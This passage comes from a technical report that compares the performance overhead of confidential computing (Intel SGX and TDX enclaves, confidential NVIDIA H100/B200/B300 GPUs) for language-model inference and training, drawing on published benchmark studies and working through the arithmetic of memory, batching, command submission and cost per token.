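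Crossings add the most relative overhead to short jobs. The smallest network in the 2023 tests needed 5 to 7 microseconds for its calculation, and the two crossings it required took about 4 microseconds. For the larger networks the crossings hardly mattered. They also add little overhead to language models, which use neither network nor disk while generating text. For this reason, *Fortify Your Foundations* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Chrapek and colleagues, attributes most of the overhead of language models to protected memory access. Interrupts still force a few exits. Linux interrupts each core about 250 times per second, and each exit and return takes 20,000 cycles, for a total of 5 million cycles per second, or less than 0.2% of a 3 GHz core's time.

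Threads that wait for one another can cause far more exits. With the standard lock in Intel's toolkit, a thread that finds the lock taken leaves the enclave to sleep, and the thread that releases the lock must also leave to wake it. Lutsch and colleagues made 16 threads compete for a shared list of tasks. A list protected by this lock had 75% lower throughput than a lock-free list inside the enclave, but there was no significant difference between them outside it.

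A confidential VM avoids most of these crossings because it contains its own operating system.

### Translating addresses in a virtual machine

Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones using tables stored in memory. The processor keeps recent translations on the chip. A virtual machine uses two sets of tables, one for the guest and one for the host. With the usual four-level tables, a translation that isn't already on the chip can take up to 24 memory reads, compared with 4 outside a virtual machine.

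Larger pages reduce the number of translations. The 14 GB of weights in the smaller Llama 2 model occupy about 3.4 million pages of 4 KB, 6,700 pages of 2 MB or 14 pages of 1 GB. Chrapek and colleagues reserved 1 GB pages for their TDX machine but found that TDX used 2 MB pages anyway. They estimated the resulting slowdown by switching an ordinary VM from 1 GB to 2 MB pages, which made it 3.19 to 5.20% slower. SGX enclaves that run directly on the host don't use the second set of tables.

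### Traffic between sockets

Many servers have two processor sockets, each with its own memory. A processor can also use the other's memory, but more slowly, an arrangement called non-uniform memory access (NUMA). A NUMA node is a group of cores with the memory closest to them. The link between the sockets runs outside the chips, where an attacker could tap it, so a dedicated unit in each processor encrypts enclave traffic and protects it against tampering and replay.

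Encrypting traffic on the link between CPU sockets slows it moderately. When Lutsch and colleagues placed all the data on one socket and all the threads on the other, a single-threaded scan inside an enclave reached 77% of its unprotected speed. With 16 threads, it reached 96% because the link itself had become the bottleneck.

Poor memory placement causes a larger slowdown. An operating system normally tries to put data near the thread that uses them, and a program can request a location. Enclaves lack this control, so all their memory may be on one socket while half of their threads run on the other. In the database tests, a join that used 32 cores on two sockets was slower than the same join on 16 cores of one socket. Neural networks still gained from the second socket, but less than they did outside an enclave. In the 2023 tests, VGG19 ran 12.9 times as fast on 16 cores as on one inside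 an enclave, and 13.9 times as fast outside. With 32 cores on two sockets, the speedups were 17.0 inside and 24.9 outside.

### Llama 2 on one and two sockets

Chrapek and colleagues made the most detailed measurements for language models. They ran Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on two servers with Intel's Emerald Rapids processors, one with 32 cores per socket and the other with 60. They stored the weights as either bfloat16, which takes two bytes per number, or int8, which takes one. In the basic comparison, the model processed 1,024 input tokens (words or parts of words) and generated 128. The ranges in the table cover throughput and latency, which here means the wait for each new token.

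| Configuration | Baseline | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VM, one socket | bare machine | 1.82–5.38% |
| SGX with Gramine, one socket | bare machine | 4.80–6.15% |
| TDX, one socket | bare machine | 5.51–10.68% |
| TDX, one socket | ordinary VM | 3.02–7.01% |
| TDX, two sockets | bare machine | 12.11–23.81% |
| SGX with Gramine, two sockets | bare machine | up to 230% |

On one socket, SGX's overhead over the bare machine is about the same as TDX's overhead over an ordinary VM, so the protection itself adds a similar overhead in both. Five other models with 6 to 8 billion parameters had overheads of 3.1 to 13.1%. Latency in the single-socket tests stayed well below 200 milliseconds per token, which is roughly human reading speed. The plots exclude about 0.64% of the tokens as outliers, so a user would occasionally notice a longer pause.

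On two sockets, much of the TDX overhead comes from virtualisation. TDX was still only 4 to 10% slower than an ordinary VM that also used 2 MB pages. The extreme SGX result has a different cause. SGX presented the memory of both sockets to the program as a single block, and the group suspects that the program's memory may all have ended up on one socket.

The 70-billion-parameter model had to use both sockets because, according to the group, it did not fit in one socket's memory. The TDX driver ignored the group's instructions about where to place its memory. TDX was considerably slower than an ordinary VM with correct placement, though faster than one with no placement, and it missed the 200-millisecond target.

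The group also timed each layer of the 7-billion-parameter model under TDX. The normalisation layers, which rescale values between the main steps, had the largest relative slowdowns but make up only about 3% of the running time. Self-attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, and one of the large multiplication steps had the largest absolute slowdowns. Both move a lot of data, and the group concludes that memory encryption is a major cause. That is plausible, but address translation also slows down data-heavy layers, and the timings can't separate the two effects.

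These results are for inference and may not hold for every step around it. A pipeline that searched a document database before answering had 6 to 7% overhead under TDX, about the same as the model alone. But *Polars inside Intel SGX2 Enclaves* (2026) reports that standard business queries in a data-analysis library took 1.49 to 1.56 times as long inside an enclave as outside. Loading the data became relatively slower as the dataset grew. A prover who filters and joins large tables before training a model may therefore lose more time on that preparation than the Llama results suggest.

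### Why batch size and input length matter

A model's overhead depends heavily on its arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations it does for each byte it reads from memory. Protection slows memory reads much more than calculations, so jobs with high intensity have low overhead.

Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model generates one token for one request. The processor has to read all 14 GB of weights and do about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. That makes 14 billion operations, an intensity of one operation per byte. Each socket in the test servers has eight memory modules that together can deliver about 307 GB per second, so reading the weights takes 46 milliseconds. If the processor does 100 trillion operations per second, the calculation takes only 0.14 milliseconds.

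A server can also process several requests together as a batch. It then reads each weight once and uses it for every request, so b requests need b times the calculation but the same 46 milliseconds of reading. If protection makes reading 10% slower and leaves calculation unchanged, and the two steps happen one after the other, then

overhead = 4.6 / (46 + 0.14b).

| Batch size | Operations per byte | Reading | Calculation | Overhead |
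|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 46 ms | 0.14 ms | 10% |
| 64 | 64 | 46 ms | 9 ms | 8.4% |
| 512 | 512 | 46 ms | 72 ms | 3.9% |

Chrapek and colleagues measured a similar decline. With bfloat16 weights, the throughput overhead of TDX fell from 7–10% at small batch sizes to 4–7% at around 512, where throughput stopped rising. The decline was not steady, and the lowest overhead, 2%, occurred at a batch size of 64. With int8 weights, the overhead fell from 9–11% to 6% or less at a batch size of 64. Latency showed no such clear pattern. It was measured on two sockets, where larger batches also send more data across the link between them. Switching from bfloat16 to int8, which halves the bytes to read, almost halved the latency. This fits the idea that small batches mostly wait for memory.

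The example leaves out the key-value cache, in which a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Requests share the weights, but each needs its own cache. The 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, and each layer stores two lists of 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is about 0.5 MB per token across all layers. With 64 requests of 128 tokens each, the cache takes 4.3 GB, less than a third of the size of the weights. With 2,048 tokens each, it takes 69 GB, about five times their size.

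This explains why longer inputs first lower the overhead and then raise it. The model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so as prompts get longer, the processor at first does more calculation for each weight it reads. At a batch size of 64, the TDX overhead fell until the input reached 2,048 tokens. Beyond that point, the key-value cache no longer fitted on the chip, the processor spent increasing time fetching it, and the overhead rose to about the level of smaller batches. With larger batches, the overhead probably starts rising at shorter inputs, because they fill memory with cached tokens sooner.

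### What matrix instructions change

Recent Xeon processors have Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier work in which AMX made language models 2 to 6 times as fast. In their own bfloat16 tests, AMX improved performance by only 1 to 4% at small batch sizes but by hundreds of percent at large ones. The gain is small for small batches because the processor spends most of its time waiting for weights.

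By the same reasoning, AMX should increase the relative overhead. If calculation in the example were ten times slower, it would take 90 milliseconds for a batch of 64, and the overhead would be 3.4% instead of 8.4%. However, the group reports that AMX reduced TDX overheads by up to 30% for latency and up to 2% for throughput. They attribute the larger improvement to reduced traffic between the two sockets used in the latency tests. But they measured all these overheads against an ordinary VM with AMX switched on, so the results for TDX without AMX combine the overhead of protection with the slowdown from losing AMX. The measurements are strong evidence that AMX makes large batches faster, but they don't show whether it reduces the overhead of protection.

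The same caution applies to the int8 results without AMX. Throughput overhead reached 96% and latency overhead reached 1,700%, mostly because the software had no efficient int8 code for processors without AMX.

### Settings that avoid the worst cases

A model that fits on one socket should run there, to avoid the two-socket overhead of 12 to 24% under TDX and 230% under SGX. For enclaves, Gramine recommends the Linux command numactl, which ties both threads and memory to one NUMA node. Intel's *Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (Intel® TDX) Performance Analysis Reference Documentation* (Sebastian, Gao and Chen, 2024) recommends placing a TDX virtual machine and its network and disk devices on one node too, then testing memory latency inside the guest. On a server with several sockets, the operator can run a separate copy of the model on each. These measures rely on the untrusted host to place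 memory as requested, but a host that ignores the request can't falsify the job's result and can only slow it down.

The operator should also switch off sub-NUMA clustering, which divides one socket into several smaller NUMA nodes. The setting is meant to speed up machine learning, but the TEE drivers don't support it. In tests by Chrapek and colleagues, it raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%.

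An enclave needs enough memory from the start, and the EPC should be large enough to hold all of it. Otherwise, the paging that made VGG19 nearly five times slower on old hardware can return. Growing the enclave during a job is also slow. *Adaptive and Efficient Dynamic Memory Management for Hardware Enclaves* (2025) reports that adding a page on demand takes about 30 microseconds, compared with 8 in an ordinary process. At that rate, adding 4 GiB would take 31 seconds. The 12 seconds calculated earlier covered only the processor instructions, but each page also requires at least five switches between the enclave and the operating system. In one of the database tests, an enclave that had to grow during a join achieved 4.1% of the throughput of one with a fixed size. Gramine's preheat option touches every page during startup, which makes S larger and the first request faster.

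Programs with many threads need more enclave memory. The standard Linux memory allocator tries to reserve 64 MiB for each thread, so 32 threads request 2 GiB before they store anything. If the enclave is too small for this, some threads fall back to a much slower method that takes a whole page for every small request. The remedy in Gramine is to enlarge the enclave or change a setting so that all threads share one reserve.

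The choice of software can matter more than the choice of TEE. On the bare machine, Intel's extension for PyTorch, which uses AMX, generated text about twice as fast as the widely used Hugging Face library. Programs in an enclave sometimes fail to detect the processor's special instructions and fall back to slower code. The Gramine project reports cases of encryption libraries running 10 to 100 times slower for this reason. Gramine's manifest has options that require AMX or similar features to be present.

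Gramine can hand system calls to helper threads outside the enclave, so that the program doesn't have to leave the enclave to make them. This raised throughput by 58% in an example with the Redis database, but the feature has a known security weakness, and the Gramine project advises against using it in production. A language model that makes almost no system calls while it generates text would also gain little from it.

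## What does a confidential GPU add?

A confidential GPU does arithmetic at almost full speed, but it takes longer to receive commands and to exchange data with the CPU or with other GPUs. How much this slows a language model depends mainly on how often the GPU has to wait. In tests from 2025 and 2026, throughput fell by between less than 1% and more than half, and differences in serving software account for much of that range.

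### The path of one token

A language model first reads the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, and then generates its answer one token at a time, called decoding. Each decoding step begins on the CPU, inside the confidential VM. The scheduler, the part of the serving software that decides what the GPU does next, prepares a few short lists, such as the requests in the batch. It copies them to the GPU and submits kernels, the small programs that carry out the network's operations. The GPU runs the kernels, picks the next token and returns it to the CPU, which sends it to the user and prepares the next step.

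Without protection, the GPU reads commands and data directly from the VM's memory and writes its results there. A confidential VM doesn't let devices into its private memory, so the data have to be encrypted and passed through the bounce buffer. Since a token is only a few bytes, encryption takes almost no time. In a decoding test by Asad and Grunseid, it used 0.5% of the processor's time. Setting up each transfer and command takes much longer.

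Once the data are on the GPU, they no longer take this detour. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured a large matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. A chain of 96,000 multiplications, started with a single command, took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. A test of the GPU's own memory showed a larger loss, about 9%.

Language models run fast on a confidential GPU because their weights stay in the GPU's memory, whereas a protected CPU has to decrypt every weight it fetches from main memory. Chrapek and colleagues expected Blackwell GPUs to encrypt their memory too and to become slower as a result. But Yin and Wang describe the B300's memory as unencrypted and protected by access controls, as do Verma and Drean in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026). The measured speeds also fit that description better.

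### The cost of a command

Asad and Grunseid made the most detailed measurements of how long GPU commands take, using a server with NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. Their company, Confidential.ai, sells confidential inference and so has an interest in low overheads. Protection raised the time to submit one kernel from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds but did not change the time spent waiting for the GPU to finish. Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil also sells confidential inference, found a similar ratio on the B300, where protection raised the submission time from 7.4 to 26 microseconds. On the older Hopper generation, protection only doubled the submission time.

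Twelve microseconds matter because a decoding step can need hundreds of kernels. Software can avoid most submissions by recording a fixed sequence of kernels as a CUDA graph and replaying it with one command. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a small program that imitates a 36-layer language model and runs about 181 kernels per step.

| How the program submits its kernels | Step without protection | Step with protection | Slowdown |
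|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41 times |
| All in one graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04 times |

The kernels do the same arithmetic either way, so the test is good evidence that the slowdown comes from communication. An overhead of 12 microseconds per submission explains only part of it, because the extra 3.71 milliseconds average about 20 microseconds for each of the 181 kernels. Asad and Grunseid treat 12 microseconds as a minimum, and measured about 31 microseconds per submission when all eight GPUs in the server were in confidential mode.

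Real serving software rarely records the whole step as one graph. vLLM, a widely used open-source program, splits the graph at every attention layer, which leaves about 185 submissions per step. The expected delay is therefore

185 × 12.25 µs ≈ 2.3 ms per step.

Asad and Grunseid compared this with a real model, Qwen3.5-9B, serving eight requests at once. Protection reduced throughput from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each step produces eight tokens, so a step took 4.5 milliseconds (8/1,772 seconds) without protection and 6.8 milliseconds (8/1,179 seconds) with it, again a difference of 2.3 milliseconds.

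The close match may be partly a coincidence, because Asad and Grunseid use the same vLLM result elsewhere in the paper as an example of a different problem, lost overlap between copying and computing. If lost overlap caused part of the delay, the submissions caused less than 2.3 milliseconds of it.

A fixed delay adds a smaller percentage to a longer step. The 2.3 milliseconds lengthened this step by half, but would lengthen a 15-millisecond step by 15%. Larger batches and larger models take longer per step, so they tend to have lower percentage overheads.

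### Waiting for the token to come back

At the end of each step, the scheduler needs the token the GPU generated. Normally it requests a copy and prepares the next step while the GPU finishes the current one. In confidential mode, the same request blocks the scheduler until the copy is complete. The GPU then sits idle until the scheduler has prepared the next step.

This is the main reason Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 2% for Nemotron and up to 39% for Qwen3-8B on the same type of GPU. Both models ran on SGLang, another open-source serving program, without patches for confidential mode. The design of Nemotron, a model with 120 billion parameters, prevents steps from overlapping in either mode, while Qwen3-8B normally relies on this overlap. The table shows the results with 64 simultaneous requests.

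| | Nemotron, no overlap | Qwen3-8B, overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Time per token without protection | 21.81 ms | 5.48 ms |
| Time per token with protection | 22.17 ms | 8.28 ms |
| Extra time | 0.36 ms | 2.80 ms |
| Loss of throughput | 1.7% | 38.9% |

With Qwen3-8B, the GPU's busy time fell from 74% to 57% and its power draw from 687 to 543 watts, as expected of a GPU that is waiting. The models differ in step length as well as overlap. Nemotron's steps are four times as long, so the same delay would matter less. An extra 2.80 milliseconds would have lengthened them by only 13%, and the actual delay was about an eighth as long. Lost overlap and short steps both contribute to the 39%.

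An operator can avoid the problem by switching overlap off, but this slows the unprotected baseline too. Yin and Wang, of the confidential-computing company Phala, tested a B300 with overlap on and off, both with and without protection, running Qwen3.6-27B in vLLM with 128 simultaneous requests.

| Tokens per second | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap on | 4,522 | 3,550 |
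| Overlap off | 4,153 | 4,104 |

Overlap normally speeds up this model but slows it down in confidential mode. With overlap off in both modes, protection reduces throughput by 1%. However, an operator without a confidential GPU would leave overlap on and get 4,522 tokens per second, and the best protected result is 9% lower than that.

### What the software patches restore

A better remedy is to move the blocking copy to a separate worker thread, which waits for the token while the scheduler prepares the next step. Recent versions of NVIDIA's serving software, TensorRT-LLM, do this, as does a patched version of SGLang. In Asad and Grunseid's single-GPU tests, the patches cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected speed. For a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, the loss stayed below 1% with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten other combinations of input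 and output length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

Another patch corrects how serving software chooses its kernels. The software often measures the speed of several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. NVIDIA restricts precise timers in confidential mode because they could leak information, and the usual timer can return negative values, so the software may choose a slow kernel. The patch uses a different clock on the GPU.

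A third change affects pinned memory, which software locks in place so that the GPU can read it directly. This normally makes copies faster, but a confidential VM does not allow it. Verma and Drean found that pinned copies to a B300 fell from 55.7 GB per second to between 4 and 11. Ordinary copies fell only from 19.2 to 15.0, which made them faster than pinned copies. They could not explain why pinned memory performed so badly.

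Yin and Wang wrote a similar worker-thread patch for vLLM, but their results are less complete. With 512 simultaneous requests, it raised protected throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 without protection. This closes about half of the gap and reaches 92% of the unprotected throughput, though they describe it as recovering up to 92% of the gap. They had to return the B300 before they could repeat the test.

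Yin and Wang disagree with Asad and Grunseid about how much the submissions matter. In one of their vLLM tests, the time per token rose from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds, and 185 submissions at 12 microseconds each would explain only about a quarter of that increase. Their profiler attributed nearly all of the extra time to small copies to the GPU, about six per step. Each copy averaged 1,389 microseconds with protection and 32 without. But they estimate that setting up such a copy takes about 330 microseconds, so the rest was probably spent waiting for other work. Switching overlap off helped, but changing the copies made little difference.

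Both studies therefore point to lost overlap as a major cause. Verma and Drean's results also support Asad and Grunseid on submissions. When Verma and Drean made vLLM submit every kernel separately, the decoding overhead rose by another 25 to 35 percentage points.

### Jobs that move more data

Some services exchange much more with the GPU than a token per step. A service that runs several models on one GPU, for example, has to load new weights at every switch. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested this on an H100 and found 45 to 70% higher throughput without protection, so protection reduced throughput by 31 to 41%, mainly because of the encryption needed to load the models.

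Services also move parts of the key-value cache to the CPU's memory and bring them back when a user continues a conversation. In Yin and Wang's test, each request restored 1.1 GiB of cache, and protection increased the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Switching overlap off reduced the wait to 413 milliseconds. Competition between the large cache copies and the scheduler's small ones had caused nearly all of the added delay.

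Copies slow each other down because all transfers from one program to one GPU share the same few encrypted channels. Sixteen parallel queues copied small items no faster than one. But when Yin and Wang ran several processes, each with its own connection to the GPU, the total transfer speed rose from 11 to 34 GB per second. The same approach shortens weight loading, although the extra connections take several seconds to set up.

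Speculative decoding can also lose much of its benefit. It speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together, which requires more exchanges between CPU and GPU. On a single Blackwell GPU, Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead from 21–26% to about 70%.

### Encrypted links between GPUs

A model too large for one GPU runs on several, which exchange partial results over NVLink. Blackwell encrypts these connections. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured 11 to 12% less bandwidth when the GPU's dedicated copying hardware moved the data, and 18% less when its computing cores did. They also tested two operations in which all the GPUs exchange data at once and report a 10% loss for each, but the speeds they list imply losses of 16% and 13%. Verma and Drean report an 11% loss for large transfers on B300s.

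Protection slows short messages more than long ones. A small write from one B200 to another took 14.5 microseconds with protection and 3.7 without it. Verma and Drean found that protection added 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Hopper does not encrypt NVLink, so encryption can't be the main cause. They suspect a setup step in NVIDIA's firmware, which is not public.

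The switch that connects the GPUs can normally add up their partial results and send each one the total. Hopper's confidential mode still allows this because it treats the switch as trusted. In Blackwell's confidential mode, the switch receives only encrypted numbers and can't add them, so the GPUs have to do the additions themselves and send more data. This is safer than Hopper's arrangement, but it makes some operations slower.

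With good software, the combined effect can still be small. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on patched SGLang. For prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048, throughput fell by about 3% on eight GPUs and by 1.5% on four. The loss was larger for shorter answers and reached 14% at 256 tokens. During prefill the GPUs exchange results for the whole prompt at once, which causes a delay. Each decoding step adds little delay, so the prefill delay is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

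Protection adds much more time when the software is unpatched. Verma and Drean ran the model Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with vLLM. Protection more than doubled the time per token for a single short request and added 49% with 32 long requests.

Connections between machines are slower still. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so data must pass through the CPU. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB per second between ordinary ones.

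If a job uses several GPUs instead of one, the verifier also has to trust more software. On the B300, this software runs on the host and decides which GPUs belong to which VM and how the switches route their traffic. Yin and Wang point out that attestation covers neither this software nor its settings, and a dishonest prover would control both.

### Why the published results disagree

The table compares the main inference results. Each baseline is a virtual machine with the GPU's protection off.

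| Study | GPU and model | Software | Load | Baseline | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, Llama 2 7B | vLLM 0.8.5 | various batches and inputs | similar rented VM | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Mistral 7B | not named | 10 requests per second | same cloud machine type | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Qwen3-30B | not named | 5 requests per second | same cloud machine type | 17.5% |
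| Schambach and colleagues | H200, Llama 3.1 8B | TensorRT-LLM 0.17 | batches of 1 to 64 | same server | probably 26–39% |
| Verma and Drean | B300, Gemma 4 31B | vLLM 0.22 | 8 requests at once | same GPU setup | 11–22% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, Qwen3-8B | unpatched SGLang | 16 to 64 requests at once | same server | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | patched SGLang | 32 requests at once | same server | 1.5–3% |
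| NVIDIA | B300, Qwen3.5-397B | patched SGLang | 4 to 256 requests at once | confidential mode off | 1.0–7.5% |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the slowdown is calculated. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as a percentage of the protected speed. As a percentage of the unprotected speed, throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5%.

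Schambach and colleagues probably did the same. They report throughput overheads of 35 to 63%, depending on batch size. A drop that large would have raised the time between tokens by 54 to 169%, but they measured a rise of only 35 to 74%. The figures fit much better if unprotected throughput was 35 to 63% higher than protected throughput, which would mean protection reduced throughput by 26 to 39%.

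That is still a large loss, and the most likely reason is the software version. The group used TensorRT-LLM 0.17, while Verma and Drean used version 1.3, which has changes for confidential mode, and saw overheads as low as 1%. The H200 test also used a small model with one-byte weights. The model's steps are short, so a fixed delay is a large share of each.

Faster hardware can also increase the relative overhead. Yin and Wang ran the same workload on a B300 and on the slower RTX Pro 6000, though with different versions of vLLM. The B300 lost about 26% of its throughput and the RTX Pro 6000 about 10%. The B300 finishes its calculations sooner, but the delay in communicating with the CPU hardly changes, so that delay takes up a larger share of the total time.

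NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, which is near the best of its own results. The loss ranged from 2.0 to 7.5% with inputs of 1,024 tokens and from 1.0 to 3.6% with inputs of 8,192 tokens. These losses are broadly in line with Asad and Grunseid's results on patched software.

The two H100 studies are harder to reconcile. Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of 4 to 8% with a 7-billion-parameter model, while Wang and colleagues measured 15% with a model of about the same size. The processors may explain some of the difference, since one study used AMD and the other Intel. Chrapek and colleagues also used an older version of vLLM, which may have relied less on overlap and so left less for confidential mode to disrupt. But Wang and colleagues don't name their serving software and didn't profile the GPU, so nobody can test these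 explanations from the published data.

The fixed-rate test seems to have overloaded the machine in both modes. The average wait for a first token was 280 seconds without protection and 341 seconds with it, according to the units in the benchmark's output. Waits this long are mostly time spent in a queue. Protection also reduced throughput by 10 to 17% in a second test, which kept a set number of requests active, so overload alone does not explain the loss. Qwen3-30B reached peak throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests with protection and about 40 without it. An operator who tested only a lightly loaded machine could therefore overestimate how many users it can serve.

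Verma and Drean found that submitting a kernel took about twice as long when they switched a Blackwell machine from one protected GPU to several, but they saw no such jump on Hopper. They don't know why. NVIDIA's software is closed, and confidential mode disables the usual GPU profiling tools, so researchers have to infer causes from timings taken on the CPU.

Many of the figures also come from single runs, and an earlier test can leave a GPU in a bad state. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% loss that fell to 2% after a reboot. A difference of two or three percentage points between studies may therefore be measurement error.

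### Direct encrypted access to the GPU

The bounce buffer may eventually become unnecessary. An industry standard called TDISP lets a confidential VM check a device and then give it direct access to private memory. Hardware encrypts the traffic on the link, so the processor no longer has to encrypt it in software. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO.

Linux support is arriving in four stages, under the plan in Kardashevskiy (2025), *PCI/TSM*, a set of patches for AMD processors. The first encrypts the link, the second lets the VM accept a device, the third allows direct access to private memory, and the fourth adds device attestation. Phoronix's *Linux 6.19 Introduces PCIe Link Encryption & Device Authentication, AMD SEV-TIO Enabling* reports that Linux 6.19 includes the groundwork for the first stage. Patches for the second followed in February 2026, in Kardashevskiy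 (2026), *PCI/TSM*, but neither stage removes the bounce buffer.

Intel's version was no further along in spring 2026. *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026) proposed 31 patches in March that only encrypt the link. In May, the Linux developers accepted one of them, *coco/tdx-host* (Gao, 2026), into a development branch. The GPU and its driver must also support the standard. Schambach and colleagues report that NVIDIA's did not yet support it, and Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their B200 system.

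Direct access to the CPU's memory should make large copies much faster and may let small ones overlap with computation again. It is less certain to make commands quick to submit, because Verma and Drean found that most of the delay in submitting a kernel came from setup before the encryption. It would not reduce the delay on each exchange between GPUs.

### Cost per token on a CPU and a GPU

A GPU generates tokens much faster than a CPU but costs more to rent. If a machine costs p dollars per hour and generates r tokens per second, a million tokens cost

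1,000,000 × p / (3,600 × r) dollars.

The GPU is therefore cheaper per token only if its speedup over the CPU exceeds the ratio of its price to the CPU's. Chrapek and colleagues compared the two by running Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on a CPU under TDX and on a confidential H100 GPU, with 128 input and 128 output tokens per request. They used Google's spot prices, which are discounted rates for spare capacity.

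For small batches, the GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU, because a single request uses little of an H100's computing power. The gap narrowed as batches grew, and the costs were about equal at a batch size of 128. By then the CPU had reached its limit, and using more than 32 cores helped little.

With longer inputs, the GPU becomes cheaper than the CPU at smaller batch sizes. At a batch size of 4, the CPU had an 86% cost advantage for short inputs, but doubling the input length turned this into a 10% disadvantage. For a service that summarises long documents, the GPU could therefore be cheaper even with few users.

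Protection has little effect on the point at which the GPU becomes cheaper than the CPU, because it slowed both by similar percentages. Batch size and rental prices matter far more. But with unpatched software that loses a third of its GPU throughput, the GPU's cost per token would rise by half, and the CPU would remain cheaper up to larger batch sizes.

The exact crossover applies only to this model and these prices. The group measured the CPU on its own server and the GPU in Microsoft's cloud, then applied Google's prices. Intel, which makes the CPU, provided hardware and funding. Cheaper CPUs could also shift the result. The previous Xeon generation cost almost half as much to rent and was up to 40% slower, so its cost per token could be about 17% lower even if it were 40% slower.

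A GPU suits an accuracy test better than a chat service with few users. All the test examples are available from the start, so the prover can process them in large batches, which lowers the cost per token and the overhead of protection. A hospital that sends a short question every few minutes would probably pay less per answer on a CPU.

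## What does training cost?

Confidential GPUs train models more slowly than ordinary ones, and the slowdown depends on how often each GPU has to communicate. In tests on eight GPUs in one machine, protection lengthened training by 11 to 48%. For SGX, researchers have published training times inside the enclave but no matching times outside it. None of these studies measured training across several machines, where protection probably slows training most.

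### How training differs from inference

Training repeats the same step, often millions of times. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions for a batch of examples, as it does in inference. The backward pass works back through the layers to calculate the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error. An optimiser then uses the gradient to adjust the weights. According to Verma and Drean, the backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so a training step takes about three times as much as inference on the same batch.

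Training also needs much more memory. The common optimiser Adam keeps two running averages for every weight. In a typical setup, each weight takes 2 bytes, its gradient 2, a more precise copy of the weight 4 and the two averages 8. A model with 7 billion parameters then needs

7 billion × 16 bytes = 112 GB,

compared with 14 GB for inference. This doesn't count the intermediate results that the model keeps for the backward pass. An H100 with 80 GB can't hold all of this, so the owner has to use several GPUs or keep part of it in the CPU's memory. Either choice sends more data over protected links.

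A training run usually makes several complete passes, called epochs, over its dataset. If the data don't fit in the TEE's memory, the program has to hash them again each time it reads them, because the prover could change the files between reads.

When several GPUs train one model, they often use data parallelism, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. Before each update, the GPUs average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. The gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so every step moves a lot of data between GPUs.

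### Training inside SGX

Duddu and colleagues published three sets of training times for Laminator, all from enclaves running on a CPU.

| Source | Model and data | Epochs | Training time | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues, poster | small image network, 50,000 CIFAR images | 10 | 514 s | 51 s |
| Duddu and colleagues, first version | small image network, 50,000 CIFAR images | 52 | 3,060 s | 59 s |
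| Duddu and colleagues, first version | three-layer network, 24,000 Census records | 10 | 36 s | 3.6 s |
| Duddu and colleagues, CODASPY version | VGG11, 11,852 photographs of faces | 10 | 310 min | 31 min |
| Duddu and colleagues, CODASPY version | VGG16, 11,852 photographs of faces | 10 | 643 min | 64 min |
| Duddu and colleagues, CODASPY version | LSTM with 0.9 million parameters, 37,500 film reviews | 5 | 1,803 min | 361 min |
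| Duddu and colleagues, CODASPY version | LSTM with 2.0 million parameters, 37,500 film reviews | 5 | 3,563 min | 713 min |

VGG11 and VGG16 are image classifiers with 9 and 15 million parameters. An LSTM is an older kind of language network that reads a text one word at a time. The larger LSTM took two and a half days to train, although it has far fewer parameters than either image classifier.

The text of the first version gives about 6 minutes for the Census model, but the table in the same paper gives 36 seconds. The text is probably missing a decimal point, since 36 seconds is 0.6 minutes.

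The CODASPY version reports overheads of 0.00 to 0.32% for these proofs of training, which attest the data and settings that produced a model. The highest overhead was for a tiny Census network, where hashing and attestation added 35 milliseconds to an 11-second job. For VGG11, they added 1.2 seconds to a job of more than five hours. As with Laminator's accuracy tests, the baseline already runs inside SGX, so these percentages leave out any slowdown from SGX itself. The paper's tables include no training run outside SGX. Llama 2 inference ran about 5 to 6% slower in an enclave on one socket, but training writes much more to memory.

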